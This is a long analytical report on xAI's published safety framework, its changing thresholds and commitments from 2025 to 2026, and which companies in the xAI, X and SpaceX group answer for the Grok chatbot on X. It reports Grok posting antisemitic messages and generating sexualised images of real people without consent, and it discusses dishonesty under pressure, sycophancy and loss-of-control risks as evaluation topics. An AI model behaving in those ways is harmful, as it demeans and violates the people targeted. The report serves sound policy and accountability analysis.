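# xAI's safety framework and Grok on X: what the framework covers and which company answers for the chatbot

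## xAI, X and Grok: the companies, the product and the safety framework

Grok is both a chatbot and the family of large language models behind it. A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, summarise and argue. xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023, develops Grok and released it that November. xAI also offers Grok inside X, the social platform called Twitter until July 2023, where it replies publicly to people from its own account, @grok.

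xAI has published a safety framework, a document in which an AI developer states which grave dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Two episodes on X raised the question of how far that document reaches. In July 2025 @grok posted antisemitic messages, and in the winter of 2025–26 users had Grok make sexualised images of real people who had never agreed to it. To tell whether the framework covers such behaviour, and which company answers for it, one first has to know what "Grok" and "xAI" refer to. Both names are slippery.

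The name "Grok" is used both for xAI's models and for the product that runs on them. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, defines Grok as its "family of frontier models" in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Frontier models are large language models at the leading edge of capability. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its April 2026 lawsuit against Colorado over a state AI law, similarly describes Grok as a general-purpose large language model. But in a set of answers for consumers, xAI (2025) described Grok as a "conversational generative AI" that runs on the company's models.

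People on X interact with a deployed product that combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), any posts and search results the software fetches as context, and filters, buttons and rules about when and where the account may post. Changing the system prompt can make the same model behave quite differently the same day. A company could therefore keep every promise it has made about Grok the model while Grok the product misbehaves, and much of the argument about xAI's framework is about this difference between model and product.

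### Where people meet Grok

Users can reach Grok in four ways, which differ in who can see the answer. The most public is the @grok account. When a user writes "@grok" in a post or reply, the account answers in the same thread, visible to anyone who can read it. Users can do this under a stranger's post, so the person the answer is about may not have asked for it and may learn of it only from others.

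X also has a Grok tab, where a user talks to the chatbot in a separate window. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), which city lawyers filed over the sexualised images, describes the image tools on X. Grok returns up to four images within three to five seconds of a written request, which a user can make by tagging Grok or in the tab. An "edit image" button lets a user give Grok a photograph from an existing post, or upload one, and ask for changes. The complaint is an advocate's document and its charges need proof, but anyone with an account could check the buttons it describes.

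Outside X, people can use Grok through a separate app and the website Grok.com, with paid tiers called SuperGrok. The app can also turn pictures into video clips of six to fifteen seconds. Software developers can use the programming interface, or API, to build Grok models into their own products. In those products, xAI supplies the model and the customer decides most of what surrounds it. SpaceX sells related packages to businesses and government bodies.

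The same model can behave differently on different surfaces. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok and found that the @grok account works under different content policies from the app, with more tolerance for stereotypes, abuse, hate speech and conspiracy theories. With sexual imagery, the difference seems to run the other way. Baltimore's lawyers, relying on an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, allege that the app and website produced far more explicit pictures than the chatbot on X did. A safety test on one surface is therefore weak evidence about another, and a test of the bare model through the API is even weaker evidence about @grok.

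The documents written for users divide responsibility in the same way. In a privacy policy it has since replaced, xAI (2024) told people that X's terms and privacy policy governed their use of Grok on X. In May 2025 it was still referring these users to X's help center. xAI nevertheless receives data about X's users, and X's help page on Grok explains how they can keep their public posts and their conversations with the chatbot from being used to train models "developed by xAI", through a setting under the label "Grok & Third-party Collaborators".

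In the Colorado case, xAI said that people reach the consumer version of Grok through the standalone app or at Grok.com, and did not mention X in that sentence. The omission does not support a strong conclusion, because xAI was showing the court that it did business in Colorado, and its own app was enough to show that.

### Who owned what, and when

Musk bought Twitter, now X, in late 2022 for about $44 billion and founded xAI a few months later. For two years X and xAI were separate companies, and neither owned the other. Musk was in charge of both, and they shared several investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Fidelity. X carried Grok, and xAI drew on X.

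That ended on 28 March 2025, when xAI bought X, paying X's investors entirely in xAI shares. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία συγχώνευσης xAI και X με στόχο την ενοποίηση δεδομένων και AI* (2025), a report in the Greek technology press, says Musk announced a value of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). Musk said the deal would combine the two companies' data, models, computing power, distribution and staff.

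Sources differ on which legal entity bought which. Baltimore's lawyers, citing a news article, state that x.AI Corp. acquired X Corp., the American company that runs the platform, and that X Corp. became its subsidiary. SpaceX states in its prospectus that xAI acquired a company called X Holdings Corp., and it defines "xAI" for that period as X.AI Holdings Corp. and its subsidiaries. SpaceX's version deserves more weight because the company faces penalties under securities law if it misdescribes its own corporate history. It also agrees with Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), which identifies XAI Holdings as the owner of both the AI start-up and the social network.

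The difference affects whether Grok's developer controlled the platform. If Baltimore is right, the developer owned the platform on which Grok was posting. If the holding company owned both, they were sister companies, and neither could give the other orders as its owner. The second arrangement seems more likely, but the words "together with its subsidiaries" leave a little room for the first, since they would also fit a purchase by a company lower down in the group.

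In its consumer answers of 12 May 2025, six weeks after the merger, xAI still stated that it was a separate company from X Corp. The same sentence had appeared in its 2024 privacy policy, so xAI may have overlooked it. The statement was legally correct, because when one parent company buys another, their subsidiaries remain distinct legal persons, each with its own contracts and debts. But a reader who took "separate company" to mean "under separate ownership" would have been mistaken.

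In the second purchase, on 2 February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI and with it X. Gerut (2026) reported a combined value of $1.25 trillion in the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. In *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) describes an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, which leaves about $1 trillion for SpaceX.

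SpaceX accounts for both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that one party, here Musk, controls both sides. This allows the buyer to restate its past results as if the companies had always belonged together. SpaceX now reports its computing centres, Grok and X as a single AI segment, counts the monthly users of Grok and X in one combined figure, and describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. This is good evidence that the group runs the chatbot and the platform as one business, but it does not show who decides day to day what @grok may post.

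SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026. The offering raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Musk kept control of the company. The prospectus provides for a class of shares with ten votes each, and SpaceX told investors that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs a shareholder vote. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Four days after the listing, a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders. The prospectus is therefore strong evidence for dates and ownership, but weaker evidence for how xAI works internally.

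On 6 July 2026 the developer announced on X that it was now SpaceXAI. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reproduces the post and puts the group's market value after the June listing at $2.1 trillion. On 4 October Musk agreed on X to a second change, from "AI" to "SI" for super intelligence, after President Trump had begun pressing for that term (Jalopnik, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, 2026). Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates the first renaming to February, at the time of the purchase. That is almost certainly wrong, because the post is from July and the developer's terms of service from April and May 2026 still use the name xAI.

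Oregon and Virginia, which sued in November 2026, call the developer SpaceX Super Intelligence, which The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes as "formerly xAI". "xAI" is the clearer name for this same business because the company used it during both episodes on X.

### The legal entities

Musk said in May 2026 that xAI would cease to be a separate company within SpaceX, but users and business customers still contract with a separate company. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, in force from 10 April, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, dated 12 May, both name X.AI LLC of Nevada as the contracting party. The versions of 27 October, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC instead. The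 consumer terms describe it as a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas.

The evidence for the matching corporation is thinner. NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) mentions SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. as the target of the two state lawsuits. RadarOnline's *Elon Musk's Tech Empire Hit With Double Lawsuit* (2026) gives the full list of defendants, which includes both a Corp. and an LLC of that name. RadarOnline is a celebrity tabloid, but its list is consistent with NDTV's report and the company's own terms.

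| Company | What it does | Since when | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.AI Holdings (Corp., later LLC) | Holding company above the AI business and X | Bought X Holdings on 28 March 2025; under SpaceX since 2 February 2026 | Firm, from SpaceX |
| x.AI Corp. | Owns x.AI LLC; allegedly develops and runs Grok with it | March 2023 | Allegation by City of Baltimore |
| x.AI LLC | Develops Grok; contracted with consumers and businesses | In the developer's public documents by May 2025 | Firm, from xAI in court and from its terms |
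| X Corp. | Owns and operates X; hosts what @grok posts | Under this name since 2023 | Firm for the platform; its share in running Grok is an allegation |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, Dublin | Provides X to users in the European Union | Twitter's Irish company before the change of name | Firm for the platform; unclear for Grok |
| SpaceX (Space Exploration Technologies Corp.) | Owns the whole group | Founded in 2002; owner since 2 February 2026 | Firm, from SpaceX |
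| SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Defendant in the state lawsuits; probably x.AI Corp. under a new name | By November 2026 | Press reports; the succession is an inference |
| SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC | Contracts with consumers and businesses; probably x.AI LLC under a new name | By 27 October 2026 | Firm for the contracts; the succession is an inference |

The last two rows are based on the LLC in the October terms having the same role, state and products as x.AI LLC had in the spring. A name change is the obvious explanation, but SpaceX could also have moved the contracts to a new company. An entry in Nevada's company register would settle which happened. The difference matters to anyone with a claim from before the change, because a renamed company keeps its liabilities automatically, while a new one would have to take them over.

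x.AI LLC told a federal court that it develops Grok, X Corp. runs X, and SpaceX owns both. How the companies divide the work on Grok is less clear. Baltimore's lawyers allege that X Corp. distributes and promotes Grok, hosts what it produces and supplies the technical infrastructure through which the image tools reach users. The hosting is hard to dispute, since the pictures and replies appear on X. The lawyers also allege that X Corp. took part in developing and operating Grok, "acting jointly and in concert" with the two xAI companies. Proving that would require internal evidence, such as who employs the engineers, who can edit @grok's system prompt and who responds when the account malfunctions. The lawyers describe the activities of x.AI Corp. and x.AI LLC in almost identical words, which suggests that the city could not tell from outside how the two companies' work differs. Any agreement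 between xAI and X Corp. about Grok on the platform would clarify much of this division of work.

### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for keeping its most capable models from contributing to very large harms. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and a model that escapes its operators' control. For each harm, the developer describes the level of ability or risk at which a model would become dangerous. It then tests its models against that threshold, typically before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards that lower the risk, or withhold the model if it cannot.

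A safety framework binds the developer and covers rare catastrophes, while a platform's content rules or acceptable use policy tell users what they may not do. A chatbot that insults someone in public may break several content rules without coming near any threshold in a framework.

xAI promised to write one in May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul it was among sixteen companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They were to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they would stay below them, and refrain from developing or deploying a model or system if they could not. xAI produced a draft that February and a fuller version in August 2025, and has revised it since under the title Frontier AI Framework.

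The Seoul pledge applies to a "model or system", and a chatbot with its prompt, filters and posting rules is a system on any ordinary reading. The pledge would therefore seem to cover @grok on X. But it concerns only severe risks, and the companies themselves were to decide how serious a risk must be to count as severe. A developer could keep the pledge and still publish a framework that does not mention hate speech or sexual images.

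The pledge had no enforcement mechanism either. California has since required the largest developers by law to publish a framework, so xAI must now do part of what it had pledged voluntarily.

### Three senses of answering for a reply

People who say that a company is "responsible" for Grok often combine claims that need different evidence. An invented example helps separate them. Suppose a user posts a photo of a bakery on X and asks @grok whether the place is any good. @grok replies publicly that the owner, Marta Keane, went to prison in 2019 for poisoning customers. Neither happened, but forty thousand people have read the reply by evening.

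A company may be answerable for Grok's reply because of a promise it made, so Keane would read what the companies have published. If xAI had promised to stop Grok from accusing private persons of crimes, she could hold the company to that promise. If its framework covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the reply would not breach it, even if it damaged her trade. She might do better with the terms of service or X's rules. A company may also be legally liable for a promise if it advertises a safeguard that does not exist. Baltimore sued on this basis, claiming that X and xAI misled consumers by saying they prohibited the kind of images Grok was making.

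A company may instead answer for the reply because it controls the post. Keane would ask who could have prevented the post and who can still remove it, and the answer might be more than one company. The developer can retrain the model. Whoever has access to the system prompt can add a line about unproven accusations within minutes. X Corp. can delete the post, suspend the account, or switch off the feature that lets strangers summon the chatbot. Control in this sense depends on what each company can actually do, whatever the companies have said about it, and one company may have it before the reply appears and another an hour later.

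The third possibility is a legal duty. Keane's lawyer would want to know whom defamation law treats as the publisher of a sentence that no human wrote, and whether a platform must act once Keane has complained. Depending on the country, the law may apply to the developer or to the company that offers the platform to local users. For much of Europe, that second company is the one in Dublin, and the law may apply to it even if nobody there has worked on Grok's code.

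None of these follows from another. xAI could have had complete control over the reply without promising anything about it, and X Corp. could owe Keane a prompt removal without having helped train the model.

SpaceX's responsibility is harder to establish. As owner, it can now direct every company in the group, so it has control in the broadest sense. But a parent company is not generally liable for a subsidiary's conduct merely because it owns the shares; a claimant has to show something more, such as the parent's own part in the conduct. The timing makes this harder, because SpaceX did not buy the developer and the platform until 2 February 2026. @grok posted its antisemitic messages in July 2025, and the wave of sexualised images that Baltimore cites ran from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. By then the developer and the platform had been under common ownership for months.

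## What xAI's framework promises, from the 2025 drafts to the 2026 version

xAI has released five versions of its safety framework in under seventeen months and changed the wording a good deal, so anyone who wants to hold it to a promise about Grok needs the exact text. The first *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* appeared on 10 February 2025, as the deadline in the Seoul pledge arrived. Ten days later, xAI issued a second draft with the same title and one substantive change. The *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, was the first version xAI did not call a draft. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed on 30 December, and the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

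The June 2026 version seems to be the latest. No later version had been found by November 2026, although the company has since changed its name, and a version published under the new name would be easy to miss.

| Version | Risks covered | Numerical criteria for release | After a grave threat or incident | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 February 2025 (drafts) | Malicious use (weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, large-scale violence); loss of control | Placeholders ("X%") with example values | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement, cut off the users involved, shut the system down if necessary and review the event | Staff can report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation, and can take imminent threats to government agencies |
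| 20 August 2025 | The same two | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; it lies in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it finds this warranted; the other steps also become "may" | Unchanged |
| 30 December 2025 | The same two, now including catastrophic risk as California defines it | Unchanged | Unchanged, with a new list of ways to spot incidents | Unchanged |
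| 30 June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None; xAI must find the systemic risk acceptable before release | xAI will investigate, and will send authorities its incident report where the law requires one; it may cut off users or shut the system down | No passage on anonymous reports by staff; "employee escalation" is one way of spotting incidents |

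### The drafts of February 2025

The February drafts are mostly statements of intent. xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill and wrote "X%" in place of each threshold, with an example in brackets. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions written by virologists, the example was 15%. That is below the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged on questions from their own subfields, and below the 35.4% scored by the best language model of January 2025.

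On four of the six tests, xAI's example threshold was below a score that some existing model had already reached. A strong model could therefore have passed only if its safeguards kept it from giving the answers it knew. This fits a rule near the end of the draft that xAI's safeguards are adequate "only if" Grok's test results stay within the thresholds. That promise would have been demanding if the draft had contained real numbers instead of X's.

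xAI never filled them in. In August it kept most of the tests as things it measures, but without ceilings. It took its one number for biological and chemical weapons from a new, internal set of questions, which it had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. An outsider can in principle rerun a public test and dispute the result, but not an internal one.

The drafts also applied only to future models "not currently in development". In a data disclosure attached to the December 2025 version, xAI says that training for Grok 4 began in approximately September 2024, so the draft never covered that model. Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) noted that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, but this did not break the draft's promise to test models before release. Of the models in the disclosure, only Grok 4.1 began training after February 2025.

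xAI did break a simpler promise. In both drafts it said it planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant May 2025, and it took six. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies' safety policies that March, and xAI's was the only one with the label "draft". So for the first half of 2025, a period in which it bought X and finished Grok 4, xAI had a published framework with no working thresholds and no application to any model it then offered.

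Under the first draft, Grok could help with an otherwise restricted request only if it came from a vetted user, such as a safety auditor. The second draft differed by also exempting information that is already easy to find, including by an internet search. In August, xAI added large business customers to the vetted users.

### What one in twenty and one in two let through

The August version contains two acceptance criteria, which a model must meet before xAI deploys it. The first concerns biological and chemical weapons. xAI describes five steps towards such a weapon where it restricts Grok's help, including planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal. To meet the criterion, the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

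xAI does not disclose how many questions the test contains. Suppose there are 1,000. Grok passes if it answers 49 of them and fails if it answers 50.

How safe that is depends on which 49 questions Grok answers. If the test has 200 questions on each of the five steps, all 49 could be about laboratory methods. Grok would then answer about one in four questions on the step where a would-be poisoner may need the most help, and still pass, because the criterion applies only to the average.

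If Grok answers 4.9% of restricted questions and each attempt is independent, a persistent user who asks fourteen different ones has about an even chance of getting at least one answer. This calculation may overstate the danger, because a filter that blocks one question on a topic will probably block the next, and because some of the answers counted against Grok will be wrong or useless to an attacker. It may also understate the danger, because xAI does not specify whether the test includes jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past safeguards.

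The criterion still has some value because it is a specific number that tests can show Grok has missed, and few developers had published one. But it covers only biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on Grok's general training to refuse, saying that outside assessors had found its models less capable than a human professional. It judged the risk from nuclear and radiological weapons acceptable without setting a numerical limit.

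The second criterion is looser. xAI requires Grok's dishonesty rate to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. For example, when asked plainly, a model might say that a certain heater has caused fires, but deny it when told to write as the manufacturer's press officer. The denial counts as a lie because it contradicts what the model otherwise says is true.

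It is hard to see what danger the criterion would detect. xAI uses it to cover the whole risk of losing control of an AI system, yet a model that deceives people in nearly half the cases where it has a motive would pass. MASK tests models under deliberate pressure, so a rate of 49% does not mean that Grok lies in half its everyday answers. The 50% limit seems to come straight from the February draft, which gave "<50%" as an example beside the placeholder. xAI dropped the draft's other examples for loss of control, which concerned whether a model seeks power and accepts correction. It added a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but set no limit on it.

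Neither criterion measures abuse. A chatbot that insults a religious minority in every reply can still refuse all questions about nerve gas. It can also do well on MASK, which measures whether a model is consistent. A model that makes the same bigoted claim under pressure as when asked neutrally meets that standard.

xAI did not treat its numerical thresholds as an absolute bar to release. In both the February draft and the August version, it wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular test had identified. The August version was slightly stricter on this point. The draft's example was a model with cyber abilities that might be worth releasing "overall", whereas in August xAI wrote of releasing such a model to "certain trusted parties". But xAI also dropped the draft's rule that safeguards are adequate only within the thresholds, and wrote instead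 that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on test results.

### From "would" to "may"

The most visible change is in what xAI says it will do when it learns of an imminent and serious threat, such as a user who is close to making a nerve agent with Grok's help. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it determines that this is warranted, so staff would first have to decide whether to call.

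xAI softened the other steps in the same way. It had said it would cut off the accounts involved, would shut the system down if letting it run made a catastrophe materially more likely, and would review the event afterwards. Each "would" became "may". The February wording was not watertight either, since xAI introduced the whole list with "including potentially", so the retreat is real but smaller than the two quoted phrases suggest.

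In the June 2026 version, xAI returned to firmer language, saying it "will" investigate critical incidents and "will" give authorities a copy of its report when the law makes the incident reportable. The second commitment adds nothing to what the law already requires, and xAI no longer mentions notifying anyone when no law requires a report.

The June text widens the grounds for a shutdown. xAI may now switch off a system if running it would increase "the likelihood of a risk"; earlier versions said "a catastrophic event" rather than "a risk". xAI could therefore switch off the chatbot in response to a wave of abusive posts, but the text does not require it to.

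Every version of the framework up to December 2025 let employees report breaches anonymously and promised them protection from retaliation. The June 2026 version drops both provisions. It mentions "(anonymous) reporting channels" among the ways xAI may gather information about a model already in use, but gives employees no assurance. Employees in California don't depend on the framework for protection, because the state's frontier AI law extends whistleblower protections, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

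### What California's law adds

Before 2026, xAI mainly risked its reputation if it broke a promise in the framework. That changed when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it on 29 September 2025.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the act, requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The duty to comply matters most here because it lets the state enforce the company's own text. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, explains that the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations. This power gives no obvious legal claim to a private person who feels wronged by a chatbot.

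The developer must also review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also let the public report them and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

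The ban on misleading statements forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If xAI had announced in January 2026 that Grok answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions when its own tests showed 1 in 8, the ban would very probably have applied. It would not have covered a false announcement that Grok never undresses people in photographs, because that concerns neither catastrophic risk nor the framework. Someone misled by that announcement would have to rely on consumer law, as Baltimore has done.

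The California act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. One incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A picture that Grok makes at a user's request fits none of these three cases. The act therefore does not require xAI's framework to cover hate speech or sexual images.

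xAI published its December version two days before the act took effect. It stated there that the framework complies with the act, and it adopted the act's definition, which lowered its own bar from more than a hundred deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Most of what else is new in the text answers an item on the statute's list. California asks how a developer uses national and international standards, and xAI added a paragraph on them. California asks about internal use of models, and xAI added that it checks for catastrophic risks such as evasion of oversight before it rolls a model out widely among its own staff. It also made its "risk owners", the employees responsible for each risk, carry out periodic audits, which means that they audit their own work. Both numerical criteria survived unchanged, along with a sentence from August in which xAI said it planned to add more.

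### June 2026: acceptable risk without a number

The June 2026 version, released six months later, drops the answer rate, the dishonesty rate and the named tests. In it, xAI says it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons, and for the other risks it refers to "a set of benchmarks" without identifying them. The new version also removes the five steps towards a biological weapon and the passage in which xAI said it worked with government bodies, testing firms and academics to identify such steps.

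The 2026 version replaces them with the firmest general commitment in any version. xAI says it will proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. No earlier version made development itself depend on the outcome of an assessment. xAI also calls its evaluations a precondition for public release. It promises a full assessment at least once a year, and says it may run smaller ones after a serious incident or when a new use of the model materially increases the risk.

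The weakness is the word "acceptable". xAI refers to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgment of the evidence, but it does not publish the tiers, and it makes the judgment itself. In August 2025, a leaked test result of 80 answers out of 1,000 would have been enough to show that Grok had failed. In June 2026, the same leak would prove little, because xAI could reply that it had weighed the result with other evidence and found the risk acceptable. To show a breach, an outsider would need evidence that xAI had skipped the assessment or ignored its conclusion.

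xAI's removal of the numbers is stranger because its own assessment of the danger had become more serious. In December, it still said its models were less capable than a human professional at offensive cyber operations. In June, it wrote that frontier models can already give attackers "meaningful uplift" in finding weaknesses, developing exploits and running campaigns.

SB 53 may be part of the explanation, because a developer that must comply with its framework can be penalised for missing a number in it, which makes vague wording safer. But the law can't be the full explanation, since xAI kept both numbers in the version it wrote for that law. The June text takes its terms, including "systemic risk", from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI may have moved its figures into documents that only regulators see. The published text doesn't give enough information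 to determine the reason.

Dropping every numerical criterion looks like a material change. If it is, California's 30-day rule required xAI to justify it by the end of July 2026. xAI writes in the June text that it may change its approach as it gains experience, but that hardly explains why it removed a particular test. xAI could also have met the requirement with a separate notice.

xAI narrowed one safeguard at the same time. Earlier versions applied heightened safeguards to requests that posed a foreseeable risk of mass violence, terrorism or work on weapons of mass destruction, whatever the user's purpose. The June text applies them to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread such weapons. A user who conceals the purpose may not trigger them. The exceptions for business customers and for easily found information have gone, which pulls the other way.

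The new risk is harmful manipulation, by which xAI means the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that could cause large-scale harm. The framework has a passage on how xAI deals with each of the other three risks but none on manipulation, so it gives no test or safeguard specific to that risk.

### What outside assessors found

The most detailed comparison with other developers is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' policies and found six in xAI's, including thresholds and conditions for halting a deployment. It did not find conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, or a schedule for testing. It also singled out xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

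METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade it, so the count of six out of nine does not measure the framework's quality. The June 2026 text is stronger on two items on METR's list, because xAI now makes development conditional and schedules a yearly assessment. It no longer has the quantitative emphasis that METR thought distinctive.

The harshest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies. xAI's overall grade fell from D in the winter of 2025 to F, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. It received a D for its safety framework, the lowest grade among the five companies that have published a framework and just above the D- given to two Chinese companies that have none.

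The reviewers credited xAI with some useful threat modelling, but their main criticism was that it has no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which they said makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The Future of Life Institute also states that no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. This is slightly overstated, since xAI called its two numbers criteria "for system deployment". But the criticism seems fair in substance, because xAI never explained what happens when a model fails or who decides, and it reserved the right to release a model whose benefits outweighed a bad result.

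The institute's grading sheet refers to the August 2025 text, although xAI had replaced it in December and the institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. The mistake probably had little effect on xAI's grade, because the December version kept the same thresholds and added neither a defined decision-maker nor an independent oversight body. The June version came too late for the index. Its release condition answers part of the criticism, but the institute would probably have criticized its missing numbers.

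### Harms that no version names

None of the five texts names hate speech, harassment or non-consensual intimate images as a risk. xAI sorts model behaviour into three groups and calls the first "abuse potential", which could mislead a quick reader. The phrase refers to people abusing the model (xAI's example is vulnerability to jailbreaks), and only indirectly to people using the model to abuse others.

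Some other companies' frameworks do cover such harms. METR's comparison shows that Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory results, and that the chip maker NVIDIA covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. Most of the other companies leave such harms out, so xAI's choice to do the same is normal for the industry. But xAI had more reason than most to include them, because its chatbot posts in public.

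In the 2025 versions, xAI said it "aims to mitigate and address significant operational and societal risks". The section on these risks covers publishing test results, reviewing compliance, surveying employees, protecting the model from theft and assigning responsibility for risks. It sets no limit on what Grok may say. xAI never defined "societal risks", though in ordinary English the term would include a chatbot that spreads contempt for a minority. Even if hate speech counts, xAI mostly promises in this section to be open about its own procedures.

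The phrase "fundamental rights" in the June 2026 text does not extend the framework to sexualised images of a real person, though such images plainly affect her privacy and dignity. xAI first names four risk domains as the main pathways to severe harm, then adds that "such harms" may affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The rights in question are therefore those that a weapon, a cyberattack, a loss of control or a manipulation campaign might damage, and a fake nude picture is none of these. An organised hate campaign run with Grok's help might count as manipulation if it were large enough, but a single bigoted reply would not.

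In the June text, xAI also says it continues to look for further domains of severe risk and may assess other risks where they are relevant to a model. It adds that its research may cover effects on people, "including vulnerable groups". xAI could therefore classify mass-produced sexual images as a systemic risk without changing the text. If it did, it would have to find that risk acceptable before releasing a model. But the classification is up to xAI, and the published text does not show that it has made a decision.

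The framework's strongest basis for covering illegal sexual images is its "basic refusal policy", which does not concern society or rights. From August 2025 on, xAI said that under this policy it trains and instructs Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. Making sexual images of a child is such a crime, and in many places so is making them of an adult without consent. In June 2026, xAI dropped the condition about severe harm and referred to "criminal or dual-use activity". Read literally, this wording covers a wide range of requests, including every request for an illegal image.

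Reading the June sentence literally is risky, though. Dual-use activity means anything with both peaceful and harmful uses, which includes most of chemistry. xAI can't have meant that Grok should refuse to discuss all of that. The sentence also appears under the heading on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most importantly, xAI never attached an acceptance criterion for illegal images to the policy, so a Grok that refused only one such request in ten would meet every number xAI has published. Nor would the sentence help with most hate speech in the United States, because it is legal there.

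## Whether the framework's wording reaches Grok as it runs on X

Even a framework that named hate speech and sexual images would do nothing about @grok if it did not apply to X. The argument that it does apply is short:

1. The framework covers risks from the deployment of xAI's models.
2. Grok on X is a deployment of one of xAI's models.
3. The framework therefore covers risks from Grok on X.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The text supports the claim about deployment well. In every version since August 2025, xAI has described the framework as its approach to significant risks from the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok, so its promises still apply after a model is finished.

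A critic of xAI can show at most that the framework covers significant risks from Grok on X, because xAI wrote of "significant risks". That leaves out much of what @grok posts. In June 2026 xAI also narrowed "AI models" to "frontier AI models" without defining the term, which could matter for images. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model produces only text, and on X it makes images by calling a separate tool, Grok Imagine. If Grok Imagine is not a frontier model, it may fall outside the June wording even though the chatbot that calls it is covered. That would be a weak defence for xAI, since giving a frontier model an image tool is part of deploying it.

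### Who deploys Grok on X

In two documents dated 20 August 2025, xAI gave different accounts of who puts Grok on X. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that Grok 4 "is deployed by X Corp. on the X platform" and lists xAI's own deployments separately, as its consumer applications and its API. But in the framework, xAI said that it makes its models' operations transparent "by placing them on publicly available platforms, such as X".

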